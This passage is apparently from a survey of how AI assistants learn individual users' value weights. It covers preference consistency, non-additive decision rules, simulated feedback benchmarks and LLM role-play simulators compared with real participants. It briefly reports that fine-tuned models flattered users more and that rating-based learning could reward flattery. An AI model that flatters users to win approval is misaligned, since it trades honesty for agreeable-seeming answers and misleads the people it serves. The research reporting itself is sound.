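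Economists tried hard to eliminate these reversals by raising the stakes and improving the instructions, and mostly failed. Reversals did vanish in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can therefore become consistent, but we can't tell from this whether they discovered a preference they already had or learned to stick to one.

Some answers may have no preference behind them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguish constructed preferences from non-attitudes, which are answers people give only because someone asked. Of the two, only constructed preferences carry information about what the person cares about. They suggest looking for both by repeating and rewording questions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data on AI responses, the majority verdict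 on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. But those annotators may also have held different values from the rest, so the new verdicts aren't necessarily better.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff subtitled a 1991 article on value elicitation "Is there anything in there?" One answer is that people have basic values but have to work out what these imply for an unfamiliar question. If so, a hurried first answer may misrepresent those values, and time to reflect may help. Blair and colleagues cite Fischhoff in support of their reflective dialogue.

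Some evidence supports this reply. *Eliciting public values for complex policy decisions* describes two forums where members of the West German public considered long-term energy policy. The values a formal procedure drew from the participants conflicted substantially with their intuitive judgements, and they were eager to resolve the inconsistencies. They would have had less reason to care if they had merely made up their answers.

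*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews in which 20 people explained their kidney allocation decisions. While giving their reasons, four of them changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One first said that the hours a patient could work should be irrelevant, then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. This participant may have noticed something they had missed at first, or may have talked themselves into a new view.

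We could tell these apart better by testing people again. If reflection makes answers more representative, answers given after reflection should agree more closely with those the same person gives weeks later, and with those they give to reworded questions. Blair and colleagues' system instead relies on users to say that their view has settled.

Weights are useful to an assistant if the same ones predict Ruth's answers next week and when the question takes another form, so it may not matter whether they existed in her mind before it asked. The kidney studies suggest that weights broadly predict people's answers in this way in clear cases, and less so in close ones.

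### Rules that don't add up

A steady person may still not be adding anything. The interviews revealed several other ways of deciding:

- **Strict priorities.** One participant compared the years of life each patient would gain, and considered dependents only if the years were close.
- **Thresholds.** Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only after about five years, when they thought the danger to the patient became serious.
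- **Values that count only in combination.** Two participants thought that dependents mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough to have young children.

Suppose Nadia, another user, always picks the more honest reply, and considers kindness only when two replies are equally honest. After many questions like those in the first three rows below, the system estimates her weights as 8 for honesty and 2 for kindness. The differences show how the plainer reply compares with the gentler one.

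| Difference in honesty and kindness | Nadia's choice | Predicted chance that she picks the plainer reply |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | Plainer | 99.8% |
| (1, −3) | Plainer | 88% |
| (0, −1) | Gentler | 12% |
| (0.2, −2) | Plainer | 8% |

The weights fit all of Nadia's answers so far. In the last row, the gentler reply contains a white lie that would spare a friend a lot of hurt. The weighted total favours the lie by 2.4, so the system assigns a 92% probability to Nadia telling it, but she never would.

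Raising the honesty weight to 30 would correct this prediction, but the new weight would fail for an even smaller lie. No finite weights can reproduce her rule if options can differ in honesty by arbitrarily small amounts. If any difference in honesty is at least 0.2 and kindness never differs by more than 3, any honesty weight more than 15 times the kindness weight reproduces all her choices. A weighted sum can therefore match a strict priority when the scores are coarse, provided the system has asked about small lies.

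If a person ignores small differences, there may be no weights that fit their choices. Suppose someone picks the more honest of two drafts if the honesty scores differ by more than 0.3, and otherwise picks the kinder one. Drafts A, B and C score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on honesty, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on kindness. This person prefers B to A and C to B, because the honesty scores in each pair are close, but prefers A to C. These choices form a cycle, so no weights can fit all three, and neither can any other formula that gives each draft a single score.

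#### How much does the wrong rule cost?

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that can represent thresholds and combinations. The model replaces each weight with a curve learned from the person's choices, and the curve's shape can depend on another feature. In the model fitted to one participant from Boerstler and colleagues' first study, years of life mattered only when the patient had no dependents, and going from no dependents to one mattered much more than going from one to two.

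These details hardly improved the predictions. Across participants, the new model was 90% accurate in both of Boerstler and colleagues' studies, while ordinary logistic regression, which uses plain weights, was 90% and 89% accurate. On simulated people who followed rules taken from the interviews, the new model scored 89% and plain weights 85%. Many interviewees also said that weighting features was the strategy closest to their own, although they couldn't give exact numbers.

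Plain weights are therefore a good default for predicting ordinary choices, especially since curves need more data. But most of the test comparisons were random, and random comparisons seldom set a tiny difference on someone's top priority against a large difference on something else, the kind of choice Nadia's assistant got wrong.

Flanigan and Si measured both kinds of cost in a simulation with five features. Their simulated people followed a weighted sum when the answer was clear, but went by their most important decisive priority when they were torn or indifferent. A Bradley–Terry learner overstated the top weight by 0.13 on average, where the weights add up to one. Acting on the estimated weights lost only 1.1% of the typical gap between the best and worst options, but in the worst possible case it lost 17% of the largest gap.

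### What a system can do about it

The assistant can ask Ruth some questions twice to measure her *self-consistency*, meaning how well her answers agree. This sets a practical limit on prediction, since no system can reliably predict an answer that changes when she is asked again. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions when the stakes are high, but think a single session may be enough when preferences are clear or mistakes matter little.

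Each repeat takes one extra judgement, and a few repeats reveal little about one person. If three questions are repeated, someone who gives the same answer 80% of the time will match on all three about half the time, but so will one in eight people who answer by tossing a coin. Even with ten repeats, about one in six coin-tossers would match on seven or more. When only ten questions can be asked, it makes more sense to estimate typical self-consistency from many users and repeat only one or two of Ruth's closest calls. The repeats should come days later, so that she doesn't just answer from memory.

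**The assistant could give older answers less weight.** Keswani and colleagues suggest in *Moral Change or Noise?* that this could be appropriate when a person's moral views have really changed. But it throws away information if the changes were only noise. If each answer counts 10% less than the one after it, the estimate can never be more precise than one from 19 equally weighted answers, however many Ruth gives. With a 5% discount, the limit is 39. For ten value dimensions, 19 answers is fewer than two per dimension, so the assistant would have to keep asking just to maintain a rough estimate. It would waste less information to use a smaller discount and ask Ruth for her reasons when a new answer contradicts an old one.

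**Accepting "I can't decide" as an answer** can reduce the number of judgements needed. An undecided answer shows that the options are nearly balanced or that strong priorities conflict. In Flanigan and Si's simulation, with a moderate amount of indecision, a learner that used such answers brought the total error in the weights below 0.05 after about 25 questions. A learner that received only forced choices still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though those choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Discarding undecided answers gave the worst result, an error of 0.34.

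The simulated people reported indecision according to the formula the learner assumed, so the savings with real people would probably be smaller. But real people do seem to feel indecision that they could report. Flanigan and Si found signs of it, such as hedging or going back and forth, in the transcripts of 18 of the 20 kidney interviews.

The assistant should report its uncertainty about a person's weights, and ask again before a consequential act. Reporting uncertainty needs no extra judgements, but the stated uncertainty has to allow for weights that change and for judgements that don't follow a weighted sum. Otherwise the assistant will be as confident about Ruth a year later as it was on the day she answered, and as confident about white lies as it was about Nadia.

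Asking Ruth again takes one judgement each time, and is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the harm it would do, is greater than the harm of interrupting her. If the assistant is 86% sure which draft she wants, it should ask when sending the wrong one would be more than about seven times as bad as the interruption. That would rule out most questions about greetings and sign-offs, but not one about the reference for her former colleague. If she gives a different answer on a second day, the assistant should show her both answers and let her decide, rather than use a third answer to break the tie.

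## What can computer-generated feedback show before real people are involved?

When Ruth gives the same answer on two days, the assistant learns that she is consistent, but not whether its estimate of her weights is right. A formula-based simulator allows that check, since the researcher chooses the respondent's weights. A typical test has five steps:

1. The researcher draws a set of weights at random and hides it from the method under test. Suppose the draw is 2.4 for honesty and 1.6 for kindness, the same ratio as Ruth's 0.6 and 0.4.
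2. The simulator receives two drafts, one of them a unit more honest and a unit less kind. The weighted sums differ by 0.8, so Bradley–Terry gives the more honest draft a 69% chance.
3. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the more honest draft if the number is below 0.69. This step supplies the noise.
4. After 20 such answers about different pairs, the method estimates the weights from the drafts and the answers alone.
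5. The researcher compares the estimate with the truth. If the method gives honesty 66% of the total weight, it is wrong by six percentage points.

Repeating this for thousands of simulated respondents gives an average error. The researcher can also change the number of questions, the number of dimensions or the amount of noise, one at a time.

Knowing the true weights also makes held-out accuracy easier to interpret. On pairs like the one above, even someone who knew the simulated respondent's exact weights could predict only 69% of the answers, so a method that reaches 69% is doing as well as possible. Ruth's true weights are unknown, so if a method predicts 69% of her answers, the errors could come from noise in her answers or from wrong estimates of her weights.

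The main weakness of computer-generated feedback is that it usually comes from the same model of the respondent that the method assumes. A good result then shows that the calculations work and that 20 answers are enough to infer the weights if the model is correct, but it is not evidence that the model is correct.

Researchers can make the test harder by simulating a respondent who breaks one of the method's assumptions. Baur and colleagues tested a method that learns from several kinds of feedback by making the feedback noisier than the method assumed. They scored the resulting behaviour from 0 for random actions to about 100 for the best possible. In one small grid world, learning from comparisons alone scored 80 when the assumed noise level was right and 20 when it was too low. In another, the score fell only from 59 to 47. When the method also learned from demonstrations, ratings and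 stops, excess noise in the comparisons lowered the score by about 10 points in each world, while excess noise in the demonstrations lowered it by 50 or more. These scores are averages of ten runs with standard errors of up to 17 points, so the sizes of the drops are rough.

### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, turned this kind of test into a benchmark. It covers methods that train simulated robots to walk or handle objects by asking a teacher to compare short clips of their behaviour. Each task has a reward function, a formula that scores every step the robot takes, which the method never sees. The ideal teacher always picks the clip with the higher total. The benchmark changes this teacher in five ways, one at a time:

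| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Noisy | Chooses by Bradley–Terry, so it often gets close calls wrong |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however clear the choice |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if neither clip is good enough |
| Undecided | Calls the clips equal if their totals are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives later steps more weight, so a step ten before the end counts 35% as much as the last one |

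Lee and colleagues tested two leading methods of the time with simulated teachers. Both did fairly well when teachers skipped questions or declared ties. On a hard task, making a four-legged robot walk, these teachers were even more useful than an ideal teacher, which fits Flanigan and Si's finding that a learner benefits from hearing when people are undecided. But both methods often did badly with noisy or mistaken teachers, and this weakness would not have shown up in tests with an ideal teacher.

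The benchmark can include only the errors its designers thought of. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many answers, but errors in a consistent direction do not. Suppose a simulated Ruth gives honesty a weight of 3 and kindness a weight of 1, but notices only a third of any difference in honesty. She answers like someone who gives both a weight of 1, so more answers make the system more confident in the wrong weights.

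*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes another systematic error that the benchmark does not include. People judge a robot's move partly by what they expect the robot to do next. If they overestimate its abilities, they may prefer a risky move that only a more skilful robot could benefit from. The paper's human study found that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences.

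For personal weights, the benchmark's more basic omission is differences in priorities, like those that lead Karim and Ruth to answer differently. Within each task, all of its teachers judge by the same reward function.

### Do the results carry over to people?

Early tests comparing simulated and human feedback were fairly encouraging. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), programs learned Atari games from comparisons of short clips. In most games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of simulated answers, or slightly worse. Often they only matched the results of 40% fewer simulated answers. In Q*bert, the program trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found that annotators made mistakes 5% to 10%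 of the time. These mistakes mattered little in most games but did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

Simulated answers can also make comparisons between methods misleading. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) tested several methods with human answers and with a scripted teacher that always followed the task's reward. One existing method did much worse with the scripted teacher than with people, so a researcher who used only the scripted teacher would have underrated it. The paper's own method and another existing one performed about the same with both.

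Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, 2024) compared simulated answers with a crowd's answers on three tasks in which a simulated robot had to stand, walk or run. They found that simulated answers were a good substitute in some circumstances, and concluded that researchers are justified in using them to develop methods and to find out which parts of a method matter. Training only on the examples where people agreed most didn't meaningfully improve the robots' performance, so discarding disputed answers doesn't easily make human data as useful as simulated data.

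Despite these differences, many researchers never test their methods on people. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms with anyone other than the authors. Their list has 22 studies with such participants and 23 without, but one study appears in both groups, so "about half" is safer. Only 41% of the studies with participants included non-experts. The median number of participants was 19 among the 18 studies that reported it. The review excluded work on language models, so the proportion may differ for methods like those Ruth's assistant would use.

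Muslimani and Taylor also tested their own method with 16 people. It first trains the reward model to rate random behaviour as bad, so the teacher doesn't have to. The method had beaten a standard method in simulation, and it did so again when participants gave 40 or 48 comparisons. On one of the two tasks, it did about as well with human teachers as with simulated ones.

### Eight people and a simulated rater

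*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites this review as a reason to test with people, and compares simulated and human ratings directly. The method takes one clip from each rating level, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and adjusts the reward model until the ranking matches the ratings. The simulated rater divides the task's true reward into bands and gives each clip the rating for its band, so two clips with the same reward always get the same rating.

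Eight people rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. They chose their own scales, with 4 to 12 levels, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar rewards. Even so, the method beat an earlier rating-based one on both tasks. The hopping robot's average final reward was 1,410, compared with 724 for the earlier method. Kharyal and colleagues compared simulated and human ratings only on the arm task, where simulated ratings led to slightly better performance.

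The small gap shows that the method can tolerate untidy ratings, but it is weak evidence about learning personal values, for two reasons. First, the researchers told participants what good behaviour looked like, such as slow, controlled movements that kept the arm near the target. Muslimani and Taylor gave similar guidance. Participants were therefore applying a standard they had been given, whereas Ruth's assistant has to discover her standard.

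Second, the researchers measured success by the task's reward function, which also produced the simulated ratings. If a participant marked a clip down for something this function doesn't include, that rating counts as an error, even if it expressed what the participant cared about. Kharyal and colleagues see the differing ratings as a sign that people can express preferences the reward function doesn't include, but carelessness would also produce them. Showing some clips twice would help to distinguish between these explanations.

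Comparing each participant's own model with a pooled one would be a better test of personal weights. Participants saw 159 clips of the arm, and training used only 100 of each person's ratings, so the rest could be used for this test. Kharyal and colleagues have released the data, so other researchers could run the comparison.

### Synthetic preferences as training data

Simulated answers can also be training material, as they were for the base functions in PReF. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, which stands for few-shot preference optimization, generated over a million synthetic preferences to teach a small language model to adapt to new users. These users are role-play simulators, not formula-based ones. For general questions, such as what to do at the weekend, the process was as follows:

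1. A language model writes 30 short descriptions of people for each combination of age, gender and region, 1,500 in total.
2. Several models answer each question from different viewpoints. One response about learning to cook might suggest a video and another a class.
3. A model such as GPT-4o picks the response that the described person would prefer. If the description doesn't settle the matter, it picks at random and adds a detail to the description, so that later choices will agree with this one.
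4. It judges each pair in both orders, and the researchers discard pairs where the order changes the verdict.
5. In training, the small model sees a few of one user's choices and then a new question, and learns to favour the response that this user prefers. After practising on many users, it can adapt to a newcomer from the choices in its prompt, without further training.

The added details made the synthetic users far more consistent. Their choices went from about as unpredictable as a 66-to-34 split to about as unpredictable as a 97-to-3 split. Someone with a 97-to-3 split would give the same answer twice about 94% of the time, whereas the ten real people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did so 68% of the time after three days. Singh and colleagues found consistency crucial for learning to adapt, but the model is therefore trained on synthetic users who are much more consistent than its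 eventual users.

#### Comparing 87% with 70%

Singh and colleagues report that FSPO's responses won 87% of comparisons with synthetic users and 70% with real ones. The two figures have different baselines, so the 17-point difference doesn't measure how much performance dropped with real people.

| Task | Opponent | Who judged | FSPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three kinds of task | Original model | GPT-4o | 87% |
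| General questions | Original model | GPT-4o | 82.6% |
| General questions | Original model, with matched length and format | Real users | 68.2% |
| General questions | Model fine-tuned on the synthetic data | Real users | 72.3% |

The 70% figure averages the last two rows. The 87% figure includes two other kinds of task, writing reviews in a given style and explaining things at a given level of education, where users differ more obviously. The closest comparison is between 82.6% and 68.2%, a gap of about 14 points.

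Even this gap has several possible causes. GPT-4o was given the user's full description, and the researchers dropped its verdicts when they changed with the order of the responses, which removes many close calls. Real users had to choose every time. Close calls alone could explain the whole gap. If users chose at random in 44% of comparisons and favoured FSPO 82.6% of the time in the rest, they would favour it about 68% of the time overall.

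It is also unclear how much of the 68.2% comes from personalisation. With synthetic users, a pooled model trained on everybody's preferences beat the original model 72.4% of the time. FSPO reached 82.6% with eight of a user's choices but only 72.1% with four, so with four or fewer it did no better than the pooled model. The study with real users didn't include the pooled model. Its 50 participants chose between nine pairs of responses, then judged FSPO on 11 new questions. FSPO beat the fine-tuned model 72.3% of the time, so training on similar responses wasn't enough to match it. As with PReF, a fairer comparison would be with the pooled model, or with FSPO using another participant's choices.

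A separate test used real people's choices, from the PRISM dataset, to compare FSPO with pooled training. FSPO predicted 82.8% of held-out preferences, and the pooled method predicted 61.7%. This is better evidence that FSPO learns something about individuals. But Singh and colleagues describe the test in one paragraph and don't say how many answers it used from each person or whether the model had also trained on synthetic users.

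In the main study, Singh and colleagues asked for recommendations and avoided questions about values. It may be easier to predict whether someone would choose a museum or a hike than whether they would tell a friend that a poem doesn't work.

### From a simulated result to a claim about Ruth

Suppose a new method recovers the weights of simulated respondents to within 0.05 after 20 answers. This supports the claim that 20 answers are enough for real people if they have stable weights on the same dimensions and choose with as much noise as the simulated respondents. Simulations are also useful for finding programming errors, comparing ways of choosing questions, and ruling out methods. If a method needs 500 answers from simulated respondents who fit all its assumptions, it is unlikely to recover Ruth's weights from ten.

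The result doesn't show that 20 answers are enough for Ruth, that she decides by adding up weighted scores, or that she would be happy with what the assistant sends. It also doesn't show how many people are like Nadia, who never trades honesty for kindness. A researcher can add simulated people like Nadia and measure how poorly the method works for them, but needs data from real people to know how many to add. Simulating a million respondents instead of a thousand gives a more precise estimate of the average error, but it doesn't make the respondents more like real users.

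A small pilot study can make the simulation more realistic. If volunteers who answer the same questions twice give the same answer both times in 80% of cases, the simulated respondents should too. Under Bradley–Terry, they must then give their more likely answer about 89% of the time, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 2 between the weighted sums. The researcher can also take the spread of weights from real users, as Fradkin and colleagues did with votes on LMArena. The next step is to check whether the simulated answers contain as many ties, reversals and cycles as the volunteers' answers. If they don't, the choice model needs changing before anyone relies on its estimate of how many questions to ask.

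## How closely do language models playing a person match that person's judgements?

A researcher can adjust a formula-based simulator until its answers are as noisy as real volunteers', but a role-play simulator has no value weights to adjust. Given a description of Ruth, it may answer as she would, as a typical person of her age and job would, or as it would have answered without the description. Finding out which requires asking Ruth and the simulator the same questions.

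In PRISM-X, a large-scale study published in May 2026, Kirk and colleagues tested personalised models on real people, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant.

### What the people preferred

The participants were 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot responses for the PRISM dataset in 2023 and came back in 2025. Each of them compared four models without knowing which was which:

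- Llama 3.1, a small open model with eight billion parameters, as its developer Meta released it;
- the same model fine-tuned on everybody's PRISM preferences pooled together;
- the same model fine-tuned with P-DPO, which also learns an embedding for each person;
- a Llama model whose prompt described the person, using either demographic facts alone or a summary of their past conversations and preferences as well.

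Participants did this four times, talking once each about anything they liked, something that reflected their values, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they sent one opening message to all four models, picked the best response and kept talking to all four for at least two minutes. They then ranked and rated the conversations. They also said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model.

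| Model | Chosen after the opening message | Average rating out of 100, relative to the unmodified model | Weekly price, relative to the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with personal embeddings | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted with a description | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the pooled model, which had no information about who gave each rating, achieved about three-quarters of the gain in ratings. Personal tuning added another 1.5 points out of 100. In the final rankings, the difference between the two fine-tuned models was too small to distinguish from chance. The original 1,500 PRISM participants gave an average of about 46 ratings each, so the personal model had more ratings per person than most new users would provide.

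Some of those ratings may be out of date, although 92% of participants agreed that what they wrote in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. Kirk and colleagues offer another explanation for the small gain. People who ask about similar things may like similar responses, so the pooled model could learn which responses suit a question without any information about who is asking it.

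Participants also favored length and flattery, which have little to do with values. The fine-tuned models' first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the unmodified model. With each extra 100 characters, the odds that a participant would choose a response rose by 57%. Fine-tuning also increased flattery, and participants gave higher ratings to conversations that contained more of it. A system that estimated weights from these ratings could learn that a person likes being flattered, a preference the person might not want an assistant to act on.

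The prompted model did worse than the model without a description, largely because its responses were the shortest. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with the most capable models.

### What GPT-4o chose in their place

In the twin experiment, GPT-4o received each participant's demographic details, their statement about how AI should behave and their description of their own values. In one version, it read the participant's four conversations and ranked them. In the other, it received only the topic instructions, held its own conversations with the four models and ranked those.

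Across all participants, the simulated rankings were close to the human ones. Kirk and colleagues estimated each model's overall popularity from both sets of rankings. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.99 when GPT-4o read the human conversations and 0.98 when it held its own conversations. These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because they compare only four models, two of them clearly better than the others. When GPT-4o read the human conversations, its rankings correctly showed that fine-tuning beats prompting, but wrongly put personal tuning slightly below pooled tuning.

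Individual choices matched much less often. The last column of the table converts the reported rank correlations into the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings.

| Comparison with the person's ranking | Same first choice | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 32.3% | about 56% |
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | about 61% |
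| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | about 79% |
| Random ranking | 25% | 50% |

The third row is Kirk and colleagues' measure of self-consistency. They turned each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the participant gave in the same session. People might agree with themselves less often if they ranked the same conversations again a week later, so 68.8% may be too high a ceiling. The first row needs a different ceiling, because GPT-4o held its own conversations and so judged different material from the person. That ceiling would be how often people choose the same model again after four new conversations, which we don't know.

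### Why the totals can be right when the individuals are wrong

Imagine a simulator that ignores the person completely. For every participant, it draws a first choice at random, using the shares from the opening message: 31.8%, 28.5%, 22.0% and 17.7%. With enough participants, it reproduces the popularity of all four models almost exactly. Its chance of matching a given individual is the chance that both pick the first model, plus the chance that both pick the second, and so on:

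0.318² + 0.285² + 0.220² + 0.177² ≈ 0.26.

The simulator gets the totals right but matches a person's choice 26% of the time, barely more often than a simulator that picks each model equally often. A simulator can reproduce the totals without knowing anything about individuals, because the totals don't show which person made which choice.

An even simpler rule, always naming the most popular model, does better on individuals. It would match 31.8% of the opening choices, about the same as GPT-4o's 32.3% for the final rankings. The rule uses information about which model wrote each response, which GPT-4o did not have. But it makes the same prediction for everyone, so a simulator of Ruth should beat it. The version that read the human conversations closed only about a fifth of the gap between this rule's match rate and people's self-consistency.

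GPT-4o's mistakes also tended to cancel out. Kirk and colleagues showed the models in random order. People ranked the model shown first best 24% of the time, close to the 25% expected if position made no difference. GPT-4o did so 34% of the time when it read the human conversations and 45% when it held its own. In its own conversations, it ranked the model shown last best only 7% of the time. Since every model was equally likely to come first, this bias favoured none of them in the totals. It still made many individual predictions wrong, because GPT-4o would often have chosen differently if the same conversations had come in another order.

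GPT-4o also tended to rank longer, more specific and more flattering conversations higher, to about the same extent as the participants did. A model that wrote this way would be popular with both real and simulated users, which helps explain how a simulator can predict which model people will like on average while missing most of what distinguishes one person from another.

#### Simulated conversations

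When GPT-4o chose the subject, it tended to start familiar policy debates, such as remote work and universal basic income. Real participants also raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, immigration and recent news. Their conversations varied much more from person to person than the simulated ones did, especially about emotional wellbeing. A method tested only on the simulated conversations would rarely be tested on the subjects where people's values differ most sharply.

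The simulated users also wrote differently from real users. Another language model scored every user's messages from 1 to 10. For flattery and unwarranted agreement, real users averaged 1.2 and simulated users 3.4. For naturalness, which includes writing short, informal or ungrammatical messages, real users averaged 7.3 and simulated users 2.3. The simulated users often repeated phrases from their own descriptions, which would make it unrealistically easy for an assistant to work out what they valued.

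This changed how the tested models behaved, so GPT-4o was judging behaviour somewhat different from what they show with real people. The models flattered simulated users more than real ones and took firmer positions with the simulated users. With real users, flattery on one side tended to lead to more from the other, but when a simulated user flattered more, the model flattered slightly less in its next message.

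### Simulated editors, customers and judges

Three other studies from 2026 compared language models with people on different tasks.

The first concerns learning someone's writing style from their edits. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had GPT-4o summarise short articles and then play a user who edits the summaries for a particular audience, such as young children. They tested two ways of learning from the edits. One put the last five pairs of original and edited summaries in the prompt, and the other kept a running list of inferred preferences. In the simulation, after a single edited example, both methods produced summaries that needed less editing than those of a system that learned nothing.

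Gröner and Chiou then repeated the experiment with people. Summaries improved significantly from first to last only with the running list. That result is doubtful because it comes from eight people who all seem to have just cut sentences. Human editors also wrote much shorter texts for children, averaging 88 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 157 for GPT-4o.

This is weak evidence about which method is better. The analysis included 30 of the 76 people recruited. The researchers excluded 18 for finishing too quickly and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, though some of those 16 may have thought it was good enough. The two experiments also used different statistical comparisons. The difference in length is clearer, and it matters for learning preferences because a system trained on GPT-4o's edits would not learn how much people like to cut.

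In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. People and simulators received the same instructions and dealt with the same AI agent. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

The simulators were easier for the agent to deal with than people were. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators also tended to give all the relevant details at once and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent into a score out of 100 for similarity to people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7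 when compared with one another.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that writes research reports suited to the reader. The tool infers a profile from papers the reader has chosen, suggests ways to adapt the report, and then writes it. It did well in tests with synthetic users and language-model judges. The researchers then watched 21 computer scientists use it for 90 minutes each, with their own papers and questions. Participants were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, suggestions and adaptations. Their complaints included nine common kinds of error that the earlier tests had missed, such as claiming that something in one paper was true of all a person's work.

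Balepur and colleagues also checked whether better questions for the judges would have revealed these errors. They described each kind of error to four language models, gave them six examples, and asked them to predict whether the participant had liked a given output. The test had two liked outputs for every disliked one, so always answering "liked" would be right about 67% of the time. None of the models did significantly better than that.

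| Study | People | Result with people | Result with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gröner and Chiou | 30 people editing for an assigned audience | One of two methods improved over ten summaries | Both methods beat the baseline after one edit |
| Zhou and colleagues | 451 people acting as assigned customers | Agent completed 63.6% of tasks | Agent completed up to 77.8% |
| Balepur and colleagues | 21 people using a tool for their own research | Satisfied with 73% of outputs | No judge predicted satisfaction better than guessing the commoner answer |

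In the first two studies, people were also playing a role, so their answers reflect the role as well as their own priorities. Zhou and colleagues compared simulators with the average behaviour of groups, which a simulator could match without matching any individual. Balepur and colleagues' study is closer to Ruth's situation because participants judged whether an output suited them personally. It also had the most discouraging result, although it covers only one tool and one profession.

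Such checks are still unusual. Balepur and colleagues looked at 31 personalisation papers from a major 2025 conference on language technology and found that only two included studies with real end users.

### Do richer data and newer models help?

These results may be due to weak simulators. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and in PRISM-X it had only a short description of each person. Kirk and colleagues call this approach "relatively naive" and say that it doesn't show what better methods could achieve. Testing this explanation means looking at simulators that have more information about the person, have special training, or are based on newer models.

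#### More information about the person

The strongest support for the reply comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), since revised to use Claude Opus 5.5, a current model. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. Participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and again two weeks later. The simulators, language models playing the participants, then predicted answers they had not been given. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview or with one another.

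| Source of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulator with a paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Simulator with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulator with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulator with the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulator with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
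| Smaller model trained on other participants, with the interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Rich information about a person made the simulator much more accurate. With both sources, its accuracy was about two-thirds of the way from that of always guessing the most common answer to the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. Removing a random 80% of the interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so much of the benefit did not require the full interview.

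Even a current model given a paragraph written by the person or a list of demographic facts did hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer (second and third rows). GPT-4o had roughly this kind of information about the PRISM-X participants, so its poor match with individuals is probably not just due to its being an older model.

Two-hour interviews about participants' lives helped the same simulators predict their opinions, but not their choices in five economic games, where they decided how much real money to keep, share or risk on other people's cooperation. These games, which set a participant's own gain against someone else's, are the closest thing in the study to a conflict between values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulator with both the interview and the survey answers was wrong by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants'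 own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found much smaller benefits from detailed personal information. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to over 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and other topics, then had it simulate that person's answers in 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to hiring by algorithm. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the simulated and real answers, as a share of the scale. Accuracy was 0.748 with all the information about the person, 0.746 with demographic facts alone and 0.734 with no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629.

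The correlation between simulated and real answers improved more than accuracy did, from 0.08 with no personal information to 0.15 with demographics and 0.20 with everything. Correlation can improve even when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people rate something 2 and 4 out of 7. Predicting 3 for both is wrong by one point each time, and so is predicting 3 and 5, but only the second pair of predictions shows which person gave the higher rating. A correlation of 0.20 means that the simulated answers reflected differences between people slightly.

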